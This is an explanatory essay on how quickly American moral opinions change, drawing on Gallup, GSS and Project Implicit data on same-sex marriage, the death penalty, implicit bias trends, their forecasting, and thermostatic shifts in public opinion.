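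Generational replacement alone could not have produced the rise in support for same-sex marriage. Support among newcomers would have had to be 85 points higher than among the dying (say, 95% against 10%) every year for a quarter of a century. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, calls replacement "an inherently slow process" and singles out same-sex marriage for its pace. *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, from The Society Pages, reports that support was rising at about the same rate in every generation, from lower starting points among older people. In a Pew poll in March 2013, about a third of the people who said they had changed their minds gave knowing someone gay as the reason. A quarter said that they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. People are not always reliable judges of why their opinions changed, but there is no need to doubt that many had changed their minds.

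Support for same-sex marriage has fallen each year since 2023, to 69%, then 68%, then 65% in May 2026. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the fall came mostly from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Independents' support fell six points to 67% over the same period, while Democrats' support was 87% in both years.

Given Gallup's margin of error, none of the yearly changes in the national figure can be distinguished from chance, and the total fall of six points only just can. The fall also starts from the highest readings in the series, which are more likely than others to have been too high by chance. The 18-point change among Republicans is far more convincing, because sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about ten points, even if each sample included only 300 Republicans.

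It is less clear how many Republicans changed their minds. Gallup questions different people each year, and some supporters of same-sex marriage may have left the party while opponents joined it. Such switching would lower the Republican figure without anyone changing their view of marriage, but it could not lower the national figure, which covers all adults regardless of party.

Generational replacement has probably offset part of the fall in support. From 2002 to 2018, it added about half a point a year to acceptance of same-sex relations. At that rate, it would have raised support by two points between 2022 and 2026. Support fell by six points instead, which implies a decline of about eight points within generations.

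Gallup's other long series on the subject moved similarly, but its fall was sudden. The share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% in one year and was 62% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 56% to 41% between 2022 and 2023, according to RealClearPolling's *Support for LGBTQ Issues Falls From Biden-Era High* (2026), and has since slipped to 35%. The 56% may have been a fluke, because no earlier Republican reading had been higher than 51%. But a fall from 51% to 41% would still be large, and Republican opinion is now roughly where it was between 2005 and 2014.

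The GSS gives some independent support. In *Sexual morality*, Downey finds that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points in 30 years and has risen a little since 2020. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2021 round missed many of the most religious Americans, and their return in later rounds would raise measured opposition even if nobody had changed their mind. The survey's separate question on marriage has a different problem, an accidental wording change that came to light in the 2021 and 2022 data and that Rosenfeld (2023) describes in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*.

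### The rest of Gallup's moral list

If the decline were confined to gay rights and to Republicans, it would be natural to look for a cause in party politics. The 2026 poll makes that harder. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* covers 20 practices, and five of them lost between six and nine points in a year:

| Practice | Morally acceptable, earlier high | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
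| Birth control | 92% (2022) | 90% | 83% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 70% (2022) | 67% | 58% |
| Gambling | 71% (2020 and 2022) | 63% | 57% |
| Sex between teenagers | 46% (2022) | 41% | 35% |
| Cloning animals | – | – | 27% |

Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) gives the earlier highs for birth control and births outside marriage. Acceptance of birth control, gambling and animal cloning had been fairly steady for most of the years that Gallup has asked about them, but all three are now at record lows. Acceptance of the death penalty, medical testing on animals and changing one's gender is also at a record low. The share of Americans who consider changing one's gender acceptable fell from 46% in 2021 to 38%, and the share for abortion fell from 54% in 2024 to 49%.

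The latest fall came mainly from independents and Democrats rather than Republicans. Among independents, acceptance of gambling and of having a baby outside marriage dropped by 13 points each, and acceptance of birth control by 11. Democrats' acceptance of cloning animals, changing one's gender and polygamy dropped by 10 to 13 points.

With 20 questions, we would expect about one "significant" change each year by chance alone. The 2026 poll showed more than that, with five significant falls and no significant rises. But Gallup asked the same thousand people all 20 questions. If the sample happened to include slightly too many people with strict views, acceptance would have fallen on many questions together, and counting the questions would overstate the evidence. Acceptance of divorce fell by 14 points among independents and rose by 12 among Republicans, while the national figure moved by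 one point. This suggests caution, because it's hard to think of a moral change that would do this in a year. The 2027 poll will be a better test than any further analysis of the 2026 one.

Some of the earlier movement is more certain because it appeared in several polls in a row. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* (Newport, 2025) reviews the whole quarter-century and shows that most of the long rises had stopped or begun to reverse by 2025. Acceptance of polygamy had risen from 7% in 2001 to 23% between 2022 and 2024 before levelling off, and acceptance of pornography had fallen from 43% in 2018 to 35%. The share of Americans who found affairs acceptable hardly changed, from 7% in 2001 to 8% in 2025. In the GSS, which words its question differently, the share calling extramarital sex always wrong rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018.

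### Interracial marriage, gender roles and the death penalty

Approval of marriage between Black and white people is the best American example of a nearly complete moral change. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), 4% approved in 1958, 20% in 1968, 64% in 1997 and 94% in 2021. Approval rose by an average of 1.4 points a year over 63 years, and Gallup reports no sustained reversal. Support for same-sex marriage rose slightly faster, but for less than half as long.

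Replacement played a part, since younger people were always more approving, but the age groups in Gallup's data show that many adults also changed their minds. Everyone aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among people under 30, 56% among those aged 30 to 49 and 27% among older people. Since no age group was above 64% in 1991, approval within these generations rose by at least 27 points to reach 91% in 2021, leaving aside sampling error, immigration and differences in who survives. The trend ended near 100%, where it had little room to continue. The 2021 reading is too early to show whether approval has since declined, as it has on other questions.

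Change in attitudes to gender roles slowed much earlier. Each generation born up to 1966 was more likely than the one before to reject the idea that men should earn the money while women look after the home. Hout found that people born over the next thirty years held very similar views. Within generations, opinion became more egalitarian until the mid-1980s, stalled or slipped back a little, and later rose again to its highest levels in the decade before 2018, when the data end. The later rise shows that a trend can resume after stalling for ten years or more, although someone studying the record in the late 1990s could reasonably have concluded that the change was over. But because generations born since 1967 differ so little, generational replacement will contribute less and less to change as the older ones die.

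The death penalty is the main reason not to assume that a long trend will last. Support for executing convicted murderers was 58% when Gallup first asked in 1936, and fell to 42% by 1966. It then rose for 28 years to a peak of 80% in 1994, a time of heightened concern about crime (Gallup, in AllSides, *U.S. Support for Death Penalty Holds Above Majority Level*, 2020). Support has since lost most of that gain, and now stands at 49%, the first reading below half since 1971 (Jones, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, 2026). Gallup called this statistically similar to the 52% of a year earlier (Political Wire, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, 2026), so the loss of 31 points since 1994 matters more than the drop below 50%. The poll also followed a failed execution in Tennessee (Miller, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched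 execution*, 2026), which may have lowered support temporarily.

Generational replacement explains little of this history. Death Penalty News (2024) reprinted a Gallup analysis showing that fewer than half of adults born after 1980 favour the death penalty, compared with about six in ten older adults. Two decades earlier, the age groups did not differ meaningfully, so replacement could not have changed overall support then. Even today's gap of a little over ten points would lower support by only about 0.2 points a year. The rest of the change must have come from people changing their minds, and it differed by party. *Facts About the Death Penalty* (Anderson, 2025) reports that between 2000 and 2025 support fell from 56% to 32% among Democrats and by 21 points among independents, but stayed at about 80% among Republicans.

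Pew's recent figures conflict with Gallup's. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, found 66% in favour in July 2026. Much of the gap comes from the survey method. In 2019 and 2020 Pew asked the question online and by telephone at nearly the same times, and support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, the method Gallup uses. But a constant difference between methods can't explain why the two organisations disagree about the direction of the trend. Pew's online figure was 65% in 2019, 60% in 2021 and 66% in 2026, so it has risen since 2021 but barely changed since 2019. The decline since 1994 is too large to be in doubt, but it is uncertain whether it has continued during the 2020s.

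### What the trends have in common

The table puts these series side by side. The speeds are averages between the first and last year shown.

| Opinion | Change | Duration | Points per year | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% to 71%, 1996–2022 | 26 years | +1.7 | 65% in 2026, falling since 2023 |
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable | 40% to 71%, 2001–2022 | 21 years | +1.5 | 62% in 2026, down mostly in one year |
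| Marijuana should be legal | 17% to 67%, 1987–2018 | 31 years | +1.6 | 67% in 2018 |
| Approve of interracial marriage | 4% to 94%, 1958–2021 | 63 years | +1.4 | 94% in 2021, near its maximum |
| Reject the male breadwinner role | Rise, then a stall from the mid-1980s | Over 40 years, with interruption | Mostly replacement | At its highest in the decade to 2018 |
| Libraries should ban communist books | 42% to about 25%, from 1972 | 47 years | −0.4 | About 25% in 2019 |
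| Favour the death penalty | 58% to 42%, 1936–1966 | 30 years | −0.5 | Reversed |
| Favour the death penalty | 42% to 80%, 1966–1994 | 28 years | +1.4 | Reversed |
| Favour the death penalty | 80% to 49%, 1994–2026 | 32 years | −1.0 | 49% by telephone, 66% online |

Opinions that moved mainly because younger generations replaced older ones changed by a few tenths of a point a year. Where people also changed their minds, the average could move by one to two points a year for decades. These are some of the largest changes American surveys have recorded, so a typical moral opinion moves more slowly. Fast trends do not always reverse; support for legal marijuana and approval of interracial marriage rose about as quickly as support for same-sex marriage, and neither had reversed by the last year shown. But the clearest reversals, on same-sex relations and the death penalty, came on questions where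 many adults had changed their minds. Change through replacement is harder to reverse because the older generations have died, while adults who changed their minds can change them back.

All of these figures are American. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a comparison of Canada and the United States between 1981 and 2000 among studies finding that newer generations were more accepting of same-sex relationships and that existing generations became more accepting. This suggests that both mechanisms operate in more than one country, but it is little evidence about whether their speeds differ between countries. Americans are unusual in at least one moral judgment. Cooperman (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, reports that they were the most likely of the nationalities surveyed to call the morality of people in their own country somewhat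 or very bad. Developers in other countries should check the American timescales against local surveys before using them.

### A pause or a new trend?

Acceptance of same-sex marriage and other practices has declined since 2022. It may start rising again, or this may be the beginning of a long decline. Newport considered both possible in 2025 and advised waiting for more data.

History gives some support to the idea that the four-year decline is a pause. Smith wrote in *General Liberalism and Social Change in Post World War II America* (1980) that the liberal shift of the post-war decades had weakened but not reversed. Davis asked in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* (1992) whether it had reached a plateau. Some of the fastest liberal changes on record followed. Acceptance of same-sex relations had been falling within generations for much of the two decades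 before it began to rise rapidly, so a rapid rise can follow a decline much longer than four years.

The fall is also small compared with the rise. At the old pace of 1.7 points a year, a six-point loss undoes about three and a half years of gains. Younger Americans are still more supportive than older ones, so Gallup predicted in 2024 that support should start growing again at some point in the coming decades, provided that young adults and those who follow them keep their views.

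The death penalty is the best argument on the other side. By 1994 support for it had been rising for 28 years, two years longer than support for same-sex marriage had by 2022, but it then declined for three decades, so a long rise can clearly reverse. Acceptance of practices as different as gambling and birth control has dropped too, which would be surprising if the cause were a dispute about gay rights alone. Newport also found some signs of change among the young. Adults under 35 had recently become less accepting of pornography, teenage sex and affairs, though they had become more accepting of sex between unmarried adults, and the samples for single age groups are small.

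On same-sex marriage, the evidence so far fits a pause somewhat better, mainly because Democrats have not moved and independents have moved little. If about three in ten adults are Republicans, the Republicans who still support same-sex marriage are about 11% of the population. If they all changed sides, national support would still be about 54%. Support could fall much below that only if other groups turned too. On birth control, gambling and the other practices whose acceptance dropped in 2026, there is too little evidence to favour either reading.

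Future polls could tell the possibilities apart, but not quickly. We can compare three paths for change within generations, assuming that replacement keeps adding half a point a year.

| Within-cohort change after 2026 | Total change per year | Support for same-sex marriage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises as fast as in 2002–2018 | +1.8 points | 72% |
| Stops | +0.5 points | 67% |
| Falls as fast as in 2022–2026 | −1.5 points | 59% |

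By 2030 a single poll should be enough to distinguish renewed growth from continued decline, because the two would be 13 points apart. It would not be enough to reliably distinguish either from the middle path, where people stop changing their minds and support shifts only through generational replacement. On that path support would not return to 71% until about 2038, so even a "pause" could last 16 years from peak to recovery.

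The ages of the people whose views change would indicate sooner than the national average whether a decline will last. A decline spread evenly across generations can reverse as easily as the rise did, but if new adults are less supportive than people ten or twenty years older, they could hold average support down for half a century. Gallup would have to pool several years of polls to measure this, because a sample of a thousand includes few people in their early twenties. A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show whether the Republicans who supported same-sex marriage in 2022 have changed their minds or left the party, and whether those who changed their minds still hold the new view in the next two interviews.

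## Implicit attitudes: fourteen years of decline, then an unforecast reversal

Polls can record only what people will admit. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task, is an attempt to get around this. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that visitors to Project Implicit's website have completed the task more than forty million times. With this much data, researchers can date a change of direction in scores to within a few months, but they disagree about what the test measures.

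### How the test works

In the race version, faces and words appear one at a time, and the visitor sorts each by pressing one of two keys as quickly as possible. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, describe the standard sequence of seven blocks, totaling 180 faces and words.

| Block | Items | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
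| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words |

The software picks at random which pairing comes first. The result is a D score:

D = (average time in blocks 6 and 7 − average time in blocks 3 and 4) / standard deviation of the response times.

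Suppose a visitor takes 780 milliseconds on average when White faces share a key with good words, and 900 when Black faces do. If the standard deviation is 400 milliseconds, D is 120/400 = 0.30. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores just because they respond slowly and erratically. Scores can range from −2 to 2, and a positive score means the person was faster when the group society tends to favour shared a key with good words. Project Implicit has used thresholds of 0.15 for a weak bias, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one. The scale for openly stated preferences runs from −3 to 3, where 0 means liking both groups equally.

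### One person's score and a population's average

A single IAT score is very imprecise. Cummins and Hussey drew 2,000 random resamples of each visitor's responses to see how far the score could vary by chance. For someone who scores 0.35 on the race test, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.68, or from almost no bias to a strong one. For someone who scores 0, it runs from −0.38 to 0.38. The IAT was still the best of the six implicit measures they compared.

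Monthly averages are far more precise. About 18,000 Americans a month took the race test between 2007 and 2024, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.44. The standard error of a monthly average is therefore about 0.44/√18,000, or 0.003, so chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.006.

However, averaging removes only random error, and some of what affects the score may not be an association. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, describe implicit bias as operating without full conscious awareness or control. Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* reports that Kyle LaFollette and colleagues challenge this view. They analysed data from more than 115,000 people on 39 topics, using a model that separates how easily someone reaches the right answer from response caution, which is how certain they want to be before pressing a key.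 Response caution explained significantly more of the variation in D scores, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers of the Department of Psychological Sciences challenge the mechanism for the* test. People are especially careful with pairings that go against the usual association, which raises their scores. The researchers say this doesn't invalidate the test. But if visitors as a group became more careful with those pairings over the years, average bias would appear to rise even if no association had changed.

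Critics also doubt that the test reveals much that people wouldn't report if asked. *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020) found no support for the claim that the test usefully improves predictions. A more recent study, described in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (Dolan, 2026), gives a slightly better result. Jordan Axt and colleagues, who included both supporters and sceptics of implicit measures, had 2,114 White Americans share money with partners of different races and choose between job applicants, then take four indirect tests and answer five sets of direct questions. The indirect tests explained about 2.5% of the variation in behaviour beyond what the direct questions explained. On average, participants had a pro-White bias on the response-time tests but slightly favoured Black people in the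 tasks. A system that has to predict how one person will treat others would therefore learn much more by asking than from an IAT.

The case for using average scores is stronger than the case for using individual ones. Charlesworth and colleagues found that states where test-takers showed more implicit anti-gay bias gave Donald Trump a larger share of the 2020 vote, with a correlation of 0.61. The correlation for openly stated bias was almost the same, at 0.62. This suggests that differences between states are more than noise, but not that the test detects anything people conceal. Some psychologists argue that scores mainly reflect the norms around a person. If so, an average describes a society better than a single score describes an individual.

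### How the forecasts work

Charlesworth and colleagues forecast each monthly series with an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model. "Autoregressive" means that each prediction depends partly on previous months, "integrated" that the model usually works with changes from month to month rather than levels, and "moving average" that each prediction also depends on recent forecasting errors. The model can include seasonal terms for patterns that recur every year, such as higher bias in winter, and a drift term that adds a constant amount each month. Software chooses which of these parts to use for each series.

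One of the simplest versions is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ − θeₜ₋₁,

where yₜ is this month's average, eₜ is the part of it that the model failed to predict, and θ (theta) is a number that the software estimates from the data. If fₜ was the forecast for this month, then eₜ = yₜ − fₜ, and the forecast for next month is

fₜ₊₁ = yₜ − θeₜ = (1 − θ)yₜ + θfₜ.

When θ is between 0 and 1, this is the forgetting rule with γ = θ. A value learner with a fixed forgetting factor therefore makes the same forecast as this ARIMA model. Both are limited to predicting that the average will stay at its current estimate indefinitely. To forecast a continuing fall, a model usually needs a drift term. In the data up to 2020, the model for implicit sexuality bias needed one and the model for implicit race bias did not. This helps explain why the forecast for the next four years was a large fall in sexuality bias but only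 a small one in race bias.

The model also gives 80% and 95% intervals around each forecast, which extend 1.28 and 1.96 standard deviations of the expected forecasting error on either side, respectively. Both intervals usually widen for later months because errors accumulate.

### The decline from 2007 to 2020

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022), by Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji, used 7.1 million American tests. The start and end values below come from the trend that remained after the researchers removed seasonal patterns and noise. The implicit series on body weight begins in 2010.

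| Topic | Implicit bias (D score) | Change | Stated bias (−3 to 3) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.33 to 0.12 | −65% | 0.68 to 0.17 | −75% |
| Race | 0.33 to 0.24 | −26% | 0.32 to 0.01 | −98% |
| Skin tone | 0.33 to 0.24 | −25% | 0.27 to 0.06 | −79% |
| Age | 0.45 to 0.41 | −8% | 0.52 to 0.40 | −22% |
| Disability | 0.50 to 0.49 | −2% | 0.54 to 0.34 | −37% |
| Body weight | 0.47 to 0.47 | −1% | 0.96 to 0.67 | −31% |

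To compare these changes with polls, we can express them in standard deviations. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 0.22 points, or 0.44 standard deviations (individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.50). On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, that would be a change of 22 percentage points in 14 years, or about 1.6 a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose at almost the same rate, which suggests that implicit attitudes to gay people changed about as fast as the views people gave pollsters, though the conversion is rough. Implicit race bias fell less than half as fast, by the equivalent of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

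People reported much less bias about disability and body weight in 2020 than at the start, but their implicit scores had hardly changed. Either they had learned not to admit a preference they still had, or they had sincerely rejected it while the association remained. The two measures alone can't show which happened, but a value learner should treat the cases differently, because someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice values equal treatment whatever their response times.

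### The rise around 2016

The decline was uneven. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* reports that four of the six implicit series rose for about a year between 2015 and 2017. Charlesworth and Banaji located the turning points with software that fitted connected straight lines to each series and estimated where the slopes changed.

| Implicit bias | Began to rise | Stopped rising | Increase in D |
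|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | August 2015 | November 2016 | 0.03 |
| Disability | February 2016 | March 2017 | 0.05 |
| Race | April 2016 | April 2017 | 0.03 |
| Skin tone | July 2016 | February 2017 | 0.04 |

Stated attitudes showed no such rise. Charlesworth and Banaji suggest that Donald Trump's presidential campaign partly caused the rises in implicit bias. Trump often disparaged people over their race or weight and mocked a disabled reporter, but said relatively little about gay or elderly people. Implicit bias about age did not jump in those years, and bias about sexuality fell faster than before. Implicit race bias scores rose by 0.04 among conservatives and 0.01 among liberals. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers looked for a cause only after noticing the rises.

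Implicit race bias rose by 0.03 over a year, then fell by 0.05 from the start of 2017 to the end of 2020. If it fell steadily, it would have taken more than two years to return to its earlier level. A temporary swing of this kind can therefore last three years or more.

Overall, the 2017–2020 data followed the earlier forecasts, with bias continuing to fall or staying fairly stable, but several forecasts underestimated the decline. The central forecasts for implicit race bias and skin-tone bias were almost no change over the four years, but both fell by 17%. Only stated bias about age moved in the opposite direction from its forecast, rising by about 4%.

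### The reversal from 2021 to 2024

The next paper in the series, the preprint *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V. Increase in bias from 2021-2024*, added 2.5 million American respondents and found that bias had risen on every topic. It also covered attitudes to transgender people, which Project Implicit has measured since 2020. The table gives raw changes beside the percentages. The forecasts come from the 2007–2020 data.

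| Topic | Implicit, forecast | Implicit, actual | Actual in % | Stated, actual | Actual in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | −0.05 | +0.01 | +9% | +0.01 | +10% |
| Race | −0.02 | +0.01 | +6% | +0.03 | +79% |
| Skin tone | About 0 | +0.03 | +13% | +0.05 | +108% |
| Age | −0.01 | +0.02 | +4% | +0.01 | +3% |
| Disability | About 0 | +0.02 | +5% | +0.03 | +9% |
| Body weight | About 0 | +0.02 | +4% | +0.07 | +11% |
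| Transgender people | No forecast | +0.01 | +13% | +0.07 | +16% |

The percentages are misleading where bias started close to zero. Stated skin-tone bias more than doubled, but it rose by only 0.05 on a scale from −3 to 3. Stated body-weight bias rose by 0.07, but this was only an 11% increase because it started much higher. The 79% rise on race was a shift from a slight average preference for Black people over White people in 2021 to an average closer to no preference by the end of 2024.

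Implicit bias about sexuality was forecast to fall by 44% but rose by 9%. That rise, 0.01 in absolute terms, is equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The earlier decline was equivalent to 22 points, so "stalled" describes the change better than "reversed". On race, bias rose less over these four years than it did in a single year around 2016. The new increases stand out because they affected every topic and had lasted longer by the end of the data.

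Charlesworth and colleagues also estimated when each trend turned. Five of the six older implicit series turned between April and August 2020, and the sixth, on age, turned in December 2019. Stated attitudes on race, skin tone, disability and body weight turned about a year later, between April and December 2021. Implicit and stated attitudes on sexuality turned within a month of each other. Stated bias about age showed no recent turning point.

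If implicit attitudes reliably changed direction before explicit ones, a learner could use them as an early warning. Charlesworth and colleagues consider this possible, but their evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of one episode. Charlesworth and Banaji tested the idea on the 2007–2020 data and found that neither kind of attitude consistently moved first. The date of the turn on race is also uncertain, because implicit race bias was unusually low in the second half of 2020, after that summer's protests for racial justice. Part of the later rise may be a return from a temporary dip.

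### How badly the forecasts failed

The forecasts were wrong about the direction of change, but Charlesworth and colleagues found that at least 90% of the 48 months fell inside the 95% interval for every series with a forecast. The 80% interval contained 83% of the months for implicit race bias, 63% for sexuality, and nearly all for disability and body weight. The forecast for implicit age bias clearly failed, with only 33% of the months inside the 80% interval.

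The forecasts were about as inaccurate in 2017–2020, when they seemed to succeed, as in 2021–2024, when they seemed to fail. The average monthly error for implicit bias about sexuality fell from 0.05 to 0.04. For race it rose from 0.02 to 0.03, and for skin tone, disability and body weight it barely changed. The earlier errors attracted less attention because bias had fallen faster than expected, which still fit the general view that prejudice was declining.

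Four more years of data also changed the long-range forecasts. In January 2021, the central forecast was that implicit bias about sexuality would reach zero in under seven years. By January 2025, the forecast was almost fifteen years, with a 95% interval from about four years to fifty-two. For implicit race bias, the interval includes both a fall to zero in 35 years and a doubling in 65. Eighteen years of monthly data from millions of people are therefore not enough for this method to determine even the direction of the long-run trend.

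### Whether the visitors or the tests changed

People choose whether to visit Project Implicit, but in 2017–2020 about 76% of visitors came through an assignment for school or work, and only 6% came through their own searches, word of mouth or links in news articles.

The researchers reweight visitors to keep the demographic mix constant. If liberals make up 60% of visitors over the whole period but 65% in one year, each liberal in that year gets a weight of 60/65, or about 0.92. The researchers do the same for age, gender, race and education. They found similar trends without the weights, among people taking their first test, and among both assigned visitors and those who came by word of mouth. These checks make it unlikely that a change in the sample explains the rise, but they cannot rule out a change in something the website doesn't record.

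The new turning points come at nearly the same time on nearly every topic, which is one reason for caution about whether the reversal is real. Charlesworth and Banaji had argued that the rises around 2016 were probably real because they came at different times for different topics, whereas a technical fault should affect every topic at once. However, a fault in the tests would not explain why political groups moved apart. On sexuality, conservatives' stated bias rose by 0.29 while liberals' fell by 0.08.

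The split between liberals and conservatives also shows how much the national result depends on who visits the site. About 54% of those who took the sexuality test were liberal and 19% conservative. With those shares, the conservatives' rise of 0.29 in stated bias and the liberals' fall of 0.08 almost cancel out, leaving a rise of about 0.01 (0.19 × 0.29 − 0.54 × 0.08), which matches the published average. If each group had made up 35% of the sample, and other people hadn't changed, stated bias would have risen by about 0.07. Reweighting doesn't solve this, because it holds the political mix at the website's average rather than the country's. The small average rise may therefore greatly understate the national one.

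Changes to the tests also made the trends harder to measure. In April 2010, Project Implicit replaced the faces in its body-weight test with silhouettes. The 2022 paper began that series with the silhouettes and found a 1% fall by 2020. The newer paper combined both versions and reported a 13% rise from 2007 to 2024. Most of the difference comes from the starting value, which was 0.42 with faces and 0.47 with silhouettes. In 2023, four narrower tests largely replaced the skin-tone test. The researchers used only data from the old version, so the sample for the last two years of that series is much smaller.

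### Why the young moved most

Between 2007 and 2020, implicit bias about sexuality fell from 0.34 to 0.03 among visitors under 20, and from 0.35 to 0.24 among those over 40. From 2021 to 2024, it rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among the under-20s, but by only 0.01 among the over-40s. The rise among the under-20s was 242%, but it reversed only about a sixth of their earlier decline, and they remained far less biased than the over-40s. Implicit racial bias rose by 0.03 among the under-20s and fell slightly among the over-40s.

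Much of the rise in these figures could be a difference between successive groups of teenagers rather than young people changing their minds. Almost everyone who was 16 or older at the start of 2021 had left the under-20 group by the end of 2024, and younger teenagers had replaced them. Charlesworth and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they grouped people by birth year, but their youngest generation also gained new members as more teenagers became old enough to take the test.

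The difference affects how long the change will last. If teenagers adopted a hostile mood, it may pass as it did after 2016. If new generations are entering adulthood with more bias than those just before them, cohort replacement could slow the long decline for decades.

Surveys of adults give less reason for concern. *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* (Cox, Grace and Shields, 2026) describes a "recalibration" rather than a collapse in support. It cites a report that men born in the 2000s and men born in the 1980s have similar views on same-sex marriage, with no noticeable difference. The share of Americans who think the country needs to do more for gay rights fell from 50% in 2020 to 39% in 2025, but this could be because more people think gay people already have enough influence, not because they like gay people less. The polls and the tests may both be right, since many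 of Project Implicit's youngest visitors are too young for adult surveys.

Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that the pandemic, economic insecurity and political conflict made people fearful, and that politicians and social media turned this fear into hostility towards other groups. Young people worry more about the future, which might explain why their attitudes changed most. The researchers acknowledge that they devised this explanation after seeing the results and that their data can't test the causes it proposes.

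### Other countries

A study of 33 countries outside the United States found a similar decline in implicit bias about sexuality, but not about other topics. Yates (2025), in *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups*, describes how Benedek Kurdi, Charlesworth and colleagues analysed Project Implicit data from 1.4 million people between 2009 and 2019. Stated bias fell on all five topics, by between 18% for body weight and 43% for sexuality. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 36%, which at a constant proportional rate is about 4% a year, compared with 7% in the United States from 2007 to 2020. It fell in almost every country.

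In the international data, implicit bias about race, age and body weight did not change overall. Skin-tone bias fell and then rose, ending about 20% higher. The American decline in implicit bias about race and skin tone was therefore not part of a worldwide trend. A learner that applied American timescales elsewhere would have predicted changes that did not happen. The international data end in 2019, too early to show whether other countries had a reversal like the American one.

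### Why laboratory changes fade in days

It is easy to change a person's implicit score but hard to make the change last. In 2016, the psychologist Calvin Lai and colleagues reported two experiments, with 6,321 participants in total, that tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect when the researchers retested people several hours to several days later.

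One likely reason is that the associations themselves vary. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) used statistical models to separate the processes behind IAT responses in 2,036 people who each took the race test twice. The processes that help people respond accurately were fairly stable between tests, but the associations between race and "good" or "bad" were not. If an association depends heavily on what someone has recently seen or thought about, a short exercise can change it, but everyday experience will soon change it back.

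One person's attitude can return to normal within days while the national average declines for 14 years, possibly because people's surroundings keep renewing their associations. A laboratory exercise ends after a few minutes, but a change in the law or in how television portrays gay people affects millions of people every day for years. If so, the new average would last as long as the new surroundings do. For the same reason, a political campaign could raise bias for a year without leaving a permanent trace.

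If this explanation is right, implicit attitudes have no single half-life. A change in scores can fade within a day when its cause disappears, or last a decade when the cause remains. A learner that set its forgetting factor from the experiments would discard nearly all its evidence within a week, while one that set it from the 2007–2020 decline would keep evidence for years. Choosing between these settings would require knowing whether the cause of the change was still present.

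## Opinion that moves against the party in power

Control of the government is one cause of recurring swings in opinion. Americans tend to want less government while a Democrat is president and more while a Republican is. Political scientists call this pattern thermostatic. People's answers to pollsters can swing for years while their values stay the same, just as someone who turns the heating down in a warm room and up in a cold one still likes the same temperature.

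### Wanting more than there is now

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, started from the way pollsters ask about public spending. They rarely ask how much the government should spend. They ask whether it spends too much, too little or about the right amount, and the answer depends on what it spends already. In symbols,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level, and R, the relative preference, is how much more the public wants. R can fall because people have come to want less (P* falls) or because the government has done more (P rises).

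Wlezien measured net support for more spending (R) as the percentage of people answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". He then compared its yearly changes with changes in the money Congress set aside between 1977 and 1991. For defence, each 1% increase in funding lowered net support by 2.7 points. Support for defence spending also rose when more Americans disliked the Soviet Union, so people's underlying preferences moved too. For social programmes, a 1% increase lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people responded to total social spending rather than to each programme's own budget. The defence result comes from 15 years of data, so its direction is more certain than its size.

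### Guessing policy from the president's party

Few people follow budgets closely, so it is surprising that the model works. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues suggest that people only need to know which party holds the White House and assume that Democrats expand government and Republicans shrink it.

Their worked example uses a scale from 0 to 100, where lower numbers mean more government. Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. The public divides into three equal groups, and everyone has to say whether the government should do more or less.

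| Policy the person prefers | Answer under Democrats | Answer under Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or below | More | More |
| Between 30 and 70 | Less | More |
| 70 or above | Less | Less |
| **Share answering "more"** | **33.3%** | **66.7%** |

When Republicans replace Democrats, support for more government doubles, even though nobody's preference has changed. If each party governs for eight years, the full cycle takes sixteen. Real swings are smaller and smoother, because many people think policy is about right and because governments need time to change it.

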